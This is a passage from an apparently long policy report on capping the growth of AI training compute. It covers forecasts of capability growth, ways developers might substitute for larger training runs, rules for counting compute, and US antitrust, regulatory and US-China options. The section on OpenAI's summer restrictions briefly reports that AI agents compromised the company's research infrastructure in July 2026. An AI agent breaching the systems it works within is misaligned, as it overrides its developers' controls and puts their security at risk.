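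| What happens to algorithms | From a 7-month doubling | From a 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 7 months | 4 months |
| They keep improving 60-fold a year | 9 months | 5 months |
| They keep improving tenfold a year | 10 months | 5.5 months |
| They keep improving threefold a year | 12 months | 7 months |
| They depend on both staff and compute | 18 months | 10 months |
| They slow in proportion to compute | 23 months | 13 months |

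In the rows where algorithms keep improving, the doubling time is inversely proportional to the growth rate of effective compute. With threefold improvement, it is 7 × 1.13 ÷ 0.68, or about 12 months. If algorithms slow in proportion to compute, only the growth rates of compute matter, and the doubling time is 7 × 0.65 ÷ 0.20, or about 23 months. The row with staff uses a variant of the model in which researchers' labor counts for two-thirds of the research effort and staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year.

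Going from tasks that take a person one working day to tasks that take a month is about a 20-fold increase. At a seven-month doubling time, AI would need about two and a half years to make that step without the cap. Under the cap, it would need a little over four years if algorithms kept improving threefold, and more than eight if their improvement slowed along with compute. At a four-month doubling time, it would need a year and a half without the cap and between two and a half and five years with it.

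Whether the 12-month or 23-month figure applies depends partly on what the cap covers. If it covers only the largest training run, compute for experiments can keep growing, so algorithms could continue to improve much as before. Developers might even move spare chips from training to experiments and speed up algorithmic progress. The proportional result applies only if the cap covers all R&D compute.

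Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to a slowdown that would happen without a cap, using OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. In this scenario, AI that can do month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that can do them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The delays are longest for the most demanding milestones because more of the progress toward them comes after growth has slowed. If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays would be longer, and AI that can do week-long tasks half the time would arrive seven years late instead of two.

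The recent acceleration makes these forecasts harder to trust. The proportional model works only if the time horizon grows steadily, but Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability had grown nearly twice as fast since April 2024, probably because developers adopted reasoning models. If training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year and better algorithms alone cut the time horizon's doubling time from seven months to four, algorithmic efficiency would have to be improving about 21-fold a year instead of threefold. At that pace, a cap of 1.58 would lengthen the doubling time only from four months to about five. The table's seven-month figure for that case therefore assumes that something other than algorithms drove most of the acceleration.

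### How much compute new algorithms need

The proportional model would also be wrong if researchers could find better algorithms without much compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP of its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

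Many of the innovations took very little compute to develop. The experiments in the original transformer paper ran on one machine with eight chips and used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of Grok 4's training compute. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no FLOP, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be tested without a full training run. Some of those needed a lot of hardware for a short time.

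Barnett then estimated that a strict cap, limiting each project to the compute used to train GPT-2 or to eight H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Barnett concluded that only very tight caps would dramatically slow progress in algorithms. The true effect might be smaller, since researchers with less compute would learn to use it more carefully.

The compute used to develop algorithmic innovations has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projects that the typical innovation will need 10^24 FLOP by 2028. A cap that started at 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2027 and grew by 58% a year would be almost 800 times that in 2028. At these growth rates, the typical project wouldn't reach the cap until the early 2040s. A growth cap on the largest run would therefore barely restrict the experiments behind most new algorithms.

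The study probably understates the compute needed. Barnett counted only the experiments reported in the papers, which leaves out failed attempts and most of the later work to confirm that an idea holds up in larger models. The list also excludes post-training and anything that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google kept secret. It gives every innovation equal weight, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that a few account for most of the gains, so half of the innovations might bring far more or far less than half of the progress.

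The transformer shows how both studies could be right. Researchers discovered it with very little compute, but developers needed very large training runs to get most of the benefit. A growth cap might do little to prevent a similar discovery but still delay its benefits. It might also delay the discovery itself, because an idea that helps only in large models can look unimpressive in a small test.

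### When AI does the research

All of the doubling times above assume that AI progress does not speed up research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. In their main model, experiments are the only limit on better algorithms, so adding millions of AI researchers would not speed up algorithmic progress. If AI labor can replace some of the experiments that a cap prevents, capability growth could accelerate even while compute is capped.

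Tadepalli, of the research organization GovAI, calculates what it would take for that acceleration to sustain itself with no growth in compute or human staff. It would eventually stall unless AI improved in two ways. AI would have to become more efficient, so that the same chips could run more automated researchers. It would also have to master more research tasks, because otherwise the tasks that only humans can do would hold up the rest.

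To test whether efficiency is improving fast enough, Tadepalli divides its growth rate by that of research effort. Efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading labs has grown about 2.4-fold, so each doubling of research effort has brought 1.07 doublings of efficiency. A ratio above 1 is enough for each round of progress to lead to a larger one, and this estimate barely exceeds that threshold. The corresponding figure for mastering new tasks is 3.45, well above 1. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations.

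That 49% is not the probability that AI would escape the effect of a cap, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as a probability at all. The model leaves out the possibility that research stalls for lack of compute for training or experiments. This is nearly the opposite of what Whitfill and colleagues assume, so neither result can refute the other. After reviewing both sides, Anson Ho leans towards thinking that compute would hold back an explosion, but he still gives about a 15% chance to something like five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year.

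*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an idea of what a cap might do when the pace of research depends on both compute and AI assistance. It models the period in AI Futures Project's risk example from automated coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts. Gan assumes that quadrupling the compute for research only doubles its pace, and that research with the strongest AI goes ten times as fast as it did at the start. Under these assumptions, the period takes 18 months if compute doubles every six months.

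If R&D compute grew by only 58% a year, the period would lengthen from 18 months to about 25 under Gan's equation. If compute didn't grow at all, it would last about 32 months. A strictly proportional rule would give about 55 months under the 58% cap. The delay is much shorter under Gan's equation because most of the acceleration comes from the AI itself, which a cap on compute growth doesn't limit. A cap would therefore be most effective before AI took over much of the research.

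### What would decide between the models

The rate at which algorithms improve is the most valuable thing to measure. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Developers already have much of the necessary data, because they know how much compute each of their models used, including for post-training.

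Larger versions of Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues' experiments could show whether the biggest efficiency gains still depend on scale. This would require training models with old and new methods at several sizes, up to near the frontier, to see whether the efficiency gap between the methods keeps widening. If it does, a cap on training runs would also slow algorithmic progress. If the gap stays constant, developers could continue to benefit from better methods under a cap.

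Ho also suggests studying what happens to software progress when researchers run short of compute. A lab could give similar teams different amounts of compute for experiments and compare the improvements they find. Records of AI's contribution to software progress would help too, but they are easy to misread. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. That suggests AI is speeding up programming, but programming may not be what limits research.

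If compute growth slows without a cap, the slowdown will provide some evidence of what a cap would do. If growth in both training and R&D compute falls from 4.5-fold to 2.2-fold a year, a time horizon that had been doubling every seven months should double about every 10 months if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, and about every 13 if algorithmic progress slows with compute. It could take years to tell these cases apart. In simulated data, Ho and colleagues' method for identifying sudden accelerations detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations where the pace had not changed.

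## What developers would do instead of larger training runs

A developer that reached the cap would still have researchers, customers and many chips. It could get more capability from each FLOP of training, or use compute for work the cap doesn't count. OpenAI seems to have done both in 2025, when no cap applied. It built GPT-5 with a smaller training run than GPT-4.5's while spending more on research overall.

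### GPT-5's smaller training run

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes GPT-5's smaller training run to a change in post-training. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed new post-training methods that teach a model to reason through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old kind. The tenfold figure rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

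The Chinese company DeepSeek provides a second example. Its R1-Zero model's score on a mathematics contest rose from 10% to 71% after reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 or a larger model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experiments and post-training data to do so, while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Josh You told Transformer he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

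The pattern extended beyond OpenAI. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, even though the largest runs kept growing about fivefold a year. Suppose a cap had started at GPT-4's compute in March 2023 with g at 1.58. By September 2025 the limit would have tripled. The cap would have blocked the largest runs but allowed most of the state-of-the-art models, although developers might have had to release some of them later.

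Developers could not avoid a cap that began in 2027 in the same way, because its baseline would come from models that already use the new methods. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that pace, it would go from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in six to ten months. Once post-training makes up half of a run's compute, another tenfold increase in post-training would multiply the total by 5.5. Under a cap of 1.58x a year, that growth would take almost four years.

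If a cap covered only pre-training compute, developers could keep expanding reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, for as long as it worked. When reasoning models were new, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that rules built on pre-training scale would lose their effect if progress came from elsewhere.

Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because the easy gains from post-training would soon run out. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders can't check the forecast because they have no figure for the model's training compute.

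### Longer reasoning at inference

A finished model can also use more compute on each answer by writing more intermediate steps, or making several attempts and choosing between them. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^15 FLOP to write 10,000 tokens, assuming two operations per active parameter for each token. Rules on training compute don't count this compute when the answer goes to a customer, but they may count it when the model writes practice answers during reinforcement learning.

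It is hard to say how much training this replaces. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson use a hypothesis from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) that training and inference compute trade one for one, so a developer could halve the first, double the second and get the same performance. With long reasoning, OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI guesses that o1's extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. But o1 both had more post-training and reasoned for longer, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of either.

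Under the one-for-one hypothesis, the longer a cap lasts, the more compute a developer would need for each answer to make up for smaller training runs. If the largest runs would otherwise grow fivefold a year, a cap of 1.58-fold a year makes them 3.2 times smaller after one year and 32 times smaller after three. After three years, the developer would therefore have to use 32 times as much compute on every answer. If its chip capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, it would have about 16 times as much compute by then, enough to answer only half as many questions as before.

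A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference with every query. If the 100-billion-parameter model above wrote a billion 10,000-token answers a day, it would use as much compute every eight months as Grok 4's training did. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the growth of reinforcement learning mainly raises inference costs, which are a lasting burden. In a reply listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Jean-Stanislas Denain objects that the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast, and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales.

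Cost matters much less when a developer uses the model for its own research, because the developer has fewer questions to answer and more to gain from each answer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Developers can therefore best afford longer reasoning in AI research, which is the work that people worried about recursive self-improvement most want to slow.

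Better tools also make models more capable without further training. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's o3 did much better on tests with tools than without, and that Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model far better at programming by connecting it to outside software and databases.

### Smaller models

To distill a large model into a small one, a developer trains the small model to match the probabilities the large model assigns to each possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the correct token alone. Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

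DistilBERT still provides the clearest measurement, but it is old and tiny by today's standards. The 3% figure for its training compute also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher and to produce the teacher's predictions.

Under a cap, the teacher model's training run must stay within the limit, so distillation mainly reduces the compute needed to use the permitted capability. Developers could then use the saved compute for longer reasoning, so distillation and longer reasoning work better together than either alone.

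Another way to get a model that takes little compute to run is to train a small one on far more text than is compute-optimal under the scaling laws. One example model in the EU's guidance on measuring compute has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. The small model is about 1/290 the size of GPT-3, but its training took about 40% as much compute.

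Training a smaller model for longer saves inference compute but uses more training compute, so it is a poor way around a cap. The table shows what a smaller model would need to match the loss of a model with the ideal balance of parameters and data. It uses a simplified Chinchilla formula in which parameters and data matter equally, with both exponents set to 0.31 to fit the curve in the last section.

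| Size of model | Training tokens | Training compute | Compute per token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One half | 2.4 times | 1.2 times | 1/2 |
| One third | 5.4 times | 1.8 times | 1/3 |
| One fifth | 29 times | 5.8 times | 1/5 |
| Under one ninth | No amount is enough | | |

A developer at the limit would do better to train its best model at the ideal balance of model size and data, because it would have little compute left for longer training. Longer training is more useful for models well below the limit, where the developer has allowance to spare. The simplified formula also assumes ordinary text, so a small model trained on better data or with a good teacher model could do better than the table suggests.

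Much of that better data now comes from other models. A developer can have a strong model write explanations, exercises or worked solutions, then discard the bad ones and train another model on the rest. If both models are the same size, writing the text takes a third as much compute as training on it. If the developer keeps only one sample in ten, writing takes more than three times as much compute as training.

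Generating the synthetic text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as all of the model's pre-training, which Epoch AI considers an extreme case. Kimi K2's developers used models to build entire practice environments for post-training, with tasks, tools and grading rules. Neither example shows how much ordinary training the synthetic data replaced. Epoch AI says researchers still have a poor understanding of how much each use of compute adds to capability, or how the uses affect one another.

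### More experiments

Research is the largest use of uncounted compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on R&D compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models.

| Company | Period of R&D spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
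| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. The figures also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

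A cap on single runs would free less compute for research than these shares might suggest. Suppose a developer has 100 units of R&D compute and uses 10 for its largest run. A year later it has 220 units. Without a cap, it expands the run fivefold to 50 units and has 170 left for research. If a cap limits the run's growth to 1.58 times a year, the run gets about 16 units and research gets 204, which is 20% more than without the cap. More importantly, research compute more than doubles under the cap, from 90 units to 204, because the cap doesn't apply to it. Only a rule on R&D compute, such as the cap on capabilities research that Larsen and Dean proposed, would slow that growth.

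OpenAI's spending around the time of GPT-5 followed this pattern. Epoch AI estimated from press reports of the company's projections that OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while the final training run for its flagship model shrank. For 2026, Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds, roughly triple the year before. The forecasts in the last section differ on how many of those experiments would lead to better algorithms.

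### OpenAI's summer restrictions

OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 are a rare example of what happens inside a company when some training has to stop. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service that its reinforcement learning runs relied on, then restored it with tighter controls. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply. Until 6 August, most of the remaining work on Astra-class models tested the new safety and security measures.

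On 7 August, the company added restrictions for Astra alone because of its possible cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2%, while the number allocated to other classes of model rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

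OpenAI says this pattern is consistent with substitution and that researchers described finding other uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that the company had wanted its restriction to work, but the compute still went to other uses.

The comparison with a growth cap is loose. The August data cover one company, one kind of training and one week, and OpenAI restricted a particular model, not the amount of compute in a run. The data also don't show whether the work on other models produced anything as useful as the Astra work would have. The July episode suggests that restricting the whole training service cuts compute use in a way that restricting one model does not, at least for a few weeks. But OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month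 since tracking began in January 2025, partly because the company had more compute.

### What each counting rule includes

How much room these substitutes leave depends on how the cap counts compute. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, recommends a narrow count that leaves out discarded versions of a model and calculations repeated only to save memory. If a product combines several models, each one counts separately unless the developer trained them together. The brief doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models.

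The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count more compute. Developers of the most powerful models should generally include all compute that contributes to capability. If a model writes 100 private samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute used to write all 100 counts. But the guidelines exclude the teacher model's own training, the training of reward models (which grade answers during reinforcement learning), failed experiments with synthetic data, and research that produces only knowledge. They also accept estimates within 30% of the true figure. That margin suits a threshold for extra duties, but under a growth cap of 1.58 times a year, 30% would equal about seven months of growth.

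Aguirre's rule, in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, is the broadest. It counts every computation that could have changed the model's output, tracing back through any earlier models to the most recent point where a person made a significant change. A distilled model's total therefore includes its teacher's training compute. The rule excludes compute used on models that people try and then reject.

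Suppose a developer pre-trains a dense teacher model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The teacher writes 4 trillion tokens of private training text, and the developer keeps half. A dense student model with 100 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, including those 2 trillion. The developer then trains a reward model and uses it in reinforcement learning, which takes as much compute as the student's pre-training. The sizes of the last three items are assumptions. The table shows what would count towards the student.

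| Stage | FLOP | Pre-training only | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the teacher | 1.2 × 10^26 | No | Not mentioned | No | Yes |
| Writing the private text | 8 × 10^24 | No | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Pre-training the student | 6 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 6 × 10^24 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training the reward model | 1 × 10^24 | No | Not mentioned | No | Yes |
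| Experiments that people rejected | 5 × 10^25 | No | No | No | No |
| **Total for the student** | | **6 × 10^24** | **1.2 × 10^25 or more** | **2 × 10^25** | **1.4 × 10^26** |

The broadest total is more than 23 times the narrowest, a gap equal to almost seven years of growth at a factor of 1.58 a year. Under every rule, the teacher itself would have to comply with the cap. If the teacher had used the whole allowance, the Commission's method would still let the developer make the student immediately. Under Aguirre's method, the student would exceed the limit by about 18%, so the developer would have to wait about four months. It could avoid the wait only by using less than the full allowance on the teacher.

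Aguirre's method prevents developers from building each model on the compute of the last one without counting it. But it would be hard to apply to text from the public web, some of which other companies' models generated. Read literally, the method would add the training compute of each of those models to a new model's total. The Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. Counting a teacher model's compute again for every student model trained on its outputs would also discourage developers from making cheaper versions of models they already have, even though those versions may add little danger.

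*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticizes exclusions like the Forum's, arguing that leaving out discarded branches and repeated calculations would let developers keep much of their work from oversight. In a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend counting all compute that directly updates a deployed model unless a clear criterion excludes it. Regulators would then not have to list each new technique before counting its compute.

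These totals exclude the compute used to serve customers. Aguirre's separate ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s limits how fast a system can run and how many copies can run at once, but not how long it can spend on a problem. At that rate, a model could use 10^27 FLOP, his ceiling for training, in about 116 days.

### Where substitution runs out

Most of the substitutes still depend on a large, well-trained model. Epoch AI notes that reasoning training works well only when pre-training has produced a strong base. Distillation needs a teacher model to train the student, and most synthetic data also has to be generated by a teacher model. If the cap held back the largest models, developers could still use these methods to get more out of them at first, but the gains would probably shrink as the easy improvements ran out.

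Companies with less compute than the leaders already face something like a cap, and their record suggests that substitutes only partly make up for the missing compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that learning from the leaders is unlikely to make up for a tenfold gap. Even a company that knew exactly how a rival's new model worked would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leaders moved further ahead. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying hasn't eliminated the cost of finding out what works.

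Those companies can also learn from models larger than their own. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic said that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its models. Developers under a universal cap would lack this advantage, because nobody could lawfully exceed the shared limit to train a larger model for the others to imitate.

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for inference tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A developer that used many more tokens for each answer would have to raise prices, turn customers away or take chips from research.

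Reinforcement learning could be an exception to these limits. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson expect models to become more alike in capability as they approach the limits of predicting human text, but they are unsure whether this applies to models that learn from their own practice. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human by playing against itself, without a larger model or human games to copy. If language models could learn programming or AI research this way, a developer could keep improving them without a better teacher. A cap would slow this only if it counted the compute used for practice.

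## Who could set and revise the allowance

Someone would have to write the counting rules, set the limit and revise both as methods improve. Developers could do this by agreement, or governments could assign it to a national regulator, a joint body run by the United States and China, or an international agency. These groups differ in their powers, what they know and whom they can bind.

| Body | Legal power | Information | Speed of revision | Independence | Reach |
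|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among companies | A contract at most, and perhaps an illegal one | Each company knows its own runs | Weeks | None | Companies that sign |
| National regulator | Whatever the legislature grants | Can demand records | Months to a year | Depends on who appoints and can dismiss its heads | One country's market |
| US–China arrangement | Each government's own law | Declarations, inspections and spying | Only when both agree | None, but each side checks the other | Most frontier developers |
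| International agency | Whatever its members grant | Inspections that members allow | Slow, unless members delegate the decision | High on paper | Member countries |

### An agreement among companies

Developers could agree on a cap without waiting for a legislature, as OpenAI suggested in 2023, and could meet to revise it at any time. In the United States, though, such an agreement might be illegal.

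Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds, such as price fixing and limits on output, as illegal per se, without asking whether the agreement did any good. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, concludes that the choice of test would decide the outcome. A court that saw a pacing agreement as a bare limit on output would be unlikely to accept a safety justification.

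A growth cap could fall on either side of that line. It limits an input, the compute in one training run, and leaves each company free to serve as many customers as it can. But developers compete on how capable their models are, and a cap is meant to hold capability back. Holland & Knight treat an agreement to limit the quality or pace of production as a possible output restriction, and they list training compute among the things developers might agree to limit. They think a court would view companies very differently if they funded safety research together but each set its own timetable. That arrangement carries less legal risk because it does not include a cap.

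The Supreme Court has rejected a safety argument in an antitrust case before. In 1978 it struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society claimed that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. Informal approval from the White House would not be enough either, since the Court held in 1940 that oil companies had no immunity for a price-fixing scheme that officials had informally approved. A developer that lost such a case could owe its customers three times their losses.

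Amodei asked in September 2026 for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under a waiver. By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

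Others think the companies don't need an exemption to work on safety. Lehane said that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered a meeting to any lab with a concern and pointed to a 2014 policy statement that allows companies to share information about cyber threats. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the 2014 statement concerns technical warnings and doesn't necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development, so the officials' reassurance doesn't extend to a growth cap.

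Companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which it states whether it currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement. They have little general guidance for now. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, notes that the antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in the last weeks of the Biden administration without replacing them. The agencies have since opened an inquiry into new guidelines.

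### The Schiff–Banks bill

In July 2026, a Democratic and a Republican senator introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026). The bill would give an antitrust exemption to agreements that delay or limit the development or training of AI, provided their only purpose is to reduce certain security risks. These risks include help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way likely to cause such harms. Before starting, the companies would have to send the head of the antitrust division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for that purpose.

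A temporary limit on training a model with alarming cyber skills would fit these terms well. A cap that rises by 58% every year would fit less easily, because it applies whether or not anyone has identified a specific risk. The companies could name self-improvement as the risk, but they would have to show that any other purpose, such as saving money on chips, accounted for no more than an insubstantial part of the agreement.

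The bill would also let the Attorney General stop an agreement by showing that it was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. One of those risks is that China or another adversary develops AI in a way that threatens national security, so an administration that thought a slowdown would help China could use this provision to stop an agreement on a cap. The exemption would protect companies that wanted to cooperate, but it would not require any company to join or keep to the limit.

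*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports legislation of this kind because fear of antitrust law may deter legitimate security work. Representative Latta had offered a similar exemption in the House in June, in an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, and senators tried to add one to the annual defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

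On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported at the time. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. None of its measures limits compute or commits the companies to a common pace, though the auditors could be useful for checking FLOP counts if the companies ever adopted a cap.

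### A national regulator

A legislature could give a regulator the power to demand records, punish violations and bind unwilling developers. The companies lack these powers. No known law lets a regulator set a growth cap, but lawmakers have already had to decide who may change a compute threshold.

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend the threshold of 10^25 FLOP when better algorithms or more efficient hardware have made it out of date. The Commission can do this without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a regulation it issues itself under powers set out in the AI Act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have three months to veto the change and can extend that to six.

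California left decisions about changing the scope of its frontier AI law to its legislature. SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions that determine which developers the law covers. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will apply. Knowing in advance would matter even more under a cap, since nobody can undo a training run that exceeded it.

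Neither power would be enough to impose a cap, because the thresholds only trigger duties, but both are useful models of procedure. The Commission can act on its own but has no fixed timetable, while California's department has one but can only advise.

Under H.R. 10538, a bill in Congress, a new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would annually adjust a threshold of 10^25 operations (The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). Developers could not train models above the threshold until the new department had its staff and safety rules in place. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* adds an expert advisory board and a "corporate death penalty" for companies that evade the rules. The department would have far more power than a growth cap needs, and the bill would permanently ban superintelligence.

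Current American law offers much less authority. President Biden's reporting rule for large models, since revoked, relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry. The Standard reports that President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. The Commerce Department can restrict exports of chips and, since November, foreign customers' remote use of them, but those powers don't limit an American company's training at home. A president can also pressure companies informally, as the White House did in June.

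The FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill on frontier AI, would do little to change this. It covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations and deals with transparency, audits and incident reporting. The original text would have barred states from adding obligations in those areas, but a revision outlined in November would allow stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A state might then try its own growth cap, although companies would surely challenge it in court.

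A federal cap would probably have to survive a veto. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, while overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. After the November elections, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if every Democrat voted for a cap, an override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks more popular measures, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, could pass sooner. Incident reporting would at least get companies used to sending sensitive information to a regulator.

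### The United States and China

The United States and China could bind most of the world's frontier developers if each passed and enforced the same limit at home. So far they have agreed to a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced both on 25 September 2026 (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)), and China confirmed them the next day (Mint's *US-China AI hotline*).

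In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of these announcements mentions a limit on compute or on the pace of development.

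The incident channel is still somewhat relevant to a cap because both depend on companies first reporting to their own governments. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would need a domestic system for reporting serious incidents before the two could agree on when to notify each other. A cap would need domestic compute reports, a common way of counting compute, and a way to check the reports, whereas a government can act on an incident warning without inspecting anything.

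Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation harder. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, with their dispute over chip exports unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

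If the two governments did agree on a cap, changing it would be slow. Either could block a revision, and the United States might need Congress to pass a law before it could apply the new cap to companies. This is a good reason to write a formula into the first agreement, so that the cap could rise for years without another negotiation.

### An international agency

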